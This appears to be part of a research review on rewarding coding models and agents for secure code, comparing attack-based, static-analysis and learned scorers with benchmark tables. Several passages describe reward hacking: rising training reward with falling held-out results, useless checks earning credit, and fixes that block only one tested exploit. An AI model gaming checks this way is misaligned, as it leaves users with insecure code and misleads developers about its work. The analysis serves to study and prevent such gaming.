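An attack gives the scorer something that neither an analyzer nor a detector has, which is a record of what the program did. Le and colleagues, who built FALCON to give coding agents feedback from attacks, compared several ways of judging the same CWEval cases:

| Method of judging | Vulnerable cases caught | Secure cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 18% |
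| GPT-5.2 reading the source code | 72% | 50% |
| FALCON's fixed rules reading a record of the attack | 97% | 2% |

The comparison favours FALCON, because CWEval supplied the attack. In training, something has to invent the attacks first.

Le and colleagues then used each kind of scorer as a training reward for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Half the reward was the share of unit tests passed, and the other half came from the static analyzer that Yao and colleagues had used, a learned model called SecCodePRM, FALCON's attacks, or an average of two of these. They trained on 655 tasks and tested on 164 others, using tests that played no part in the reward. The table gives the percentage of programs that both worked and passed the security tests:

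| Security scorer | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Static analyzer and learned model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Attacks and static analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and learned model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

This is the most direct comparison of the three scorers, and training on attacks gave the best results at both model sizes. Every model's training reward rose steadily. In the smaller model, however, training on the analyzer or the learned model alone eventually lowered results on the separate tests, even as the reward kept rising. Le and colleagues did not describe the failing programs, so it is unclear whether they contained useless checks, no checks or broken features.

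Averaging the scores from the analyzer and the learned model did not help, but adding attacks to either one did. A plausible reason is that the attacks expose code that the analyzer or model wrongly accepts, while the analyzer or model covers weaknesses that no attack reaches.

To save money, Le and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, write the attacks once, after reading the untrained model's solutions, and reused them throughout training, which still took eight A100 graphics processors. They admit that reusing the attacks may encourage a model to specialize in stopping those particular ones. A program also received the full security score if no attack gave usable evidence about it. This protects correct code from false alarms, but a program with a useless check also gets the full score if no attack reaches that check.

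The attacker's strength probably matters a good deal. In the test where GPT-5.4 found attacks on 40% of tasks, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B found them on 17% when asked for the same number of attempts. Qwen3-8B was not part of that test, but it is smaller still.

### Rewarding agents for secure work on whole projects

SecureVibe, by Wang and colleagues, applies the idea to agents that build or edit whole applications. A solution scores 1 if it passes both the functional and the security tests and 0.5 if it passes only the functional tests. If it fails the functional tests, it scores −0.5, even if it is secure. Missing or unusable solutions score lower still.

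Under these rules, a useless check that fails the security tests earns 0.5, the same as no check, and a working check earns 1. But a working check that rejects one valid input in the tests earns −0.5, a point less than leaving the vulnerability open. Exploit tests therefore remove the advantage of a useless check, but the penalty for an overly strict one remains. Without that penalty, an agent could earn credit for a secure program that does nothing.

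The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 35B on examples of secure coding, security planning and security testing, then used RL. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement on AutoBaxBench. On PatchEval-Gen it slightly lowered the score, which rose just above the original model's only after RL:

| Stage | Secure and working, AutoBaxBench | Secure and working, PatchEval-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5% | 13.3% |
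| After fine-tuning | 32.2% | 12.7% |
| After RL | 33.9% | 14.0% |

Wang and colleagues describe these tasks as held out, but the number of tasks in each set matches the number they list for RL training, so the last row may include tasks the model was trained on. Results on other benchmarks are better evidence. On 140 BaxBench tasks involving types of weakness absent from training, the number of secure and working solutions rose from 15 to 19 after fine-tuning and to 25 after RL. On 78 similar tasks from SusVibes, it rose from 6 to 10 after fine-tuning and to 12 after RL. RL seems to have improved on fine-tuning even for new types of weakness, though the numbers are small.

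One obstacle was that the agent seldom earned the full reward, doing so in about 30% of its attempts on AutoBaxBench and 15% on PatchEval-Gen. If every attempt at a task is insecure, the rewards contain no information about how to make the code secure. A second version of SecureVibe addresses this by giving a copy of the model detailed hints about the vulnerability and training the agent to imitate that copy. This version did better than plain RL on PatchEval-Gen and SusVibes, where full rewards were rarest. Both versions needed special hardware (eight Nvidia B200 processors), and someone has to supply a working environment and security tests for every task.

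The other obstacle is that the tests do not cover every kind of weakness. Neither training set included file uploads, log injection or uncontrolled use of resources as a labelled weakness. *AutoBaxBuilder*, which describes how a language model generated the AutoBaxBench attacks, also leaves out improper authentication as a category because tests for other access-control faults often cover it. A sign-in route that accepts any password would lose reward only if one of those tests happened to try a wrong password.

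Another result from Wang and colleagues shows why the scorer should test security controls rather than just check that they are present. In 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes, controls aimed at the vulnerability in question correlated with passing the security tests (0.469, as noted earlier). For security controls of any kind, the correlation was −0.116, with a margin of error that includes zero. A reward for adding security code in general would therefore have favoured something that did not predict resistance to the attack.

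*P2Patch* (2026), a paper on repairing vulnerabilities, points out that one exploit demonstrates only one failure, while a proper fix also has to block similar inputs, other encodings and other routes to the same code. A reward based on a single exploit could therefore teach a model to write code that blocks only that exploit, like the program that refused two file names. *P2Patch* tests repairs with further attacks that the repairing agent has not seen. Developers could make such narrow fixes less rewarding by varying the attacks during training.
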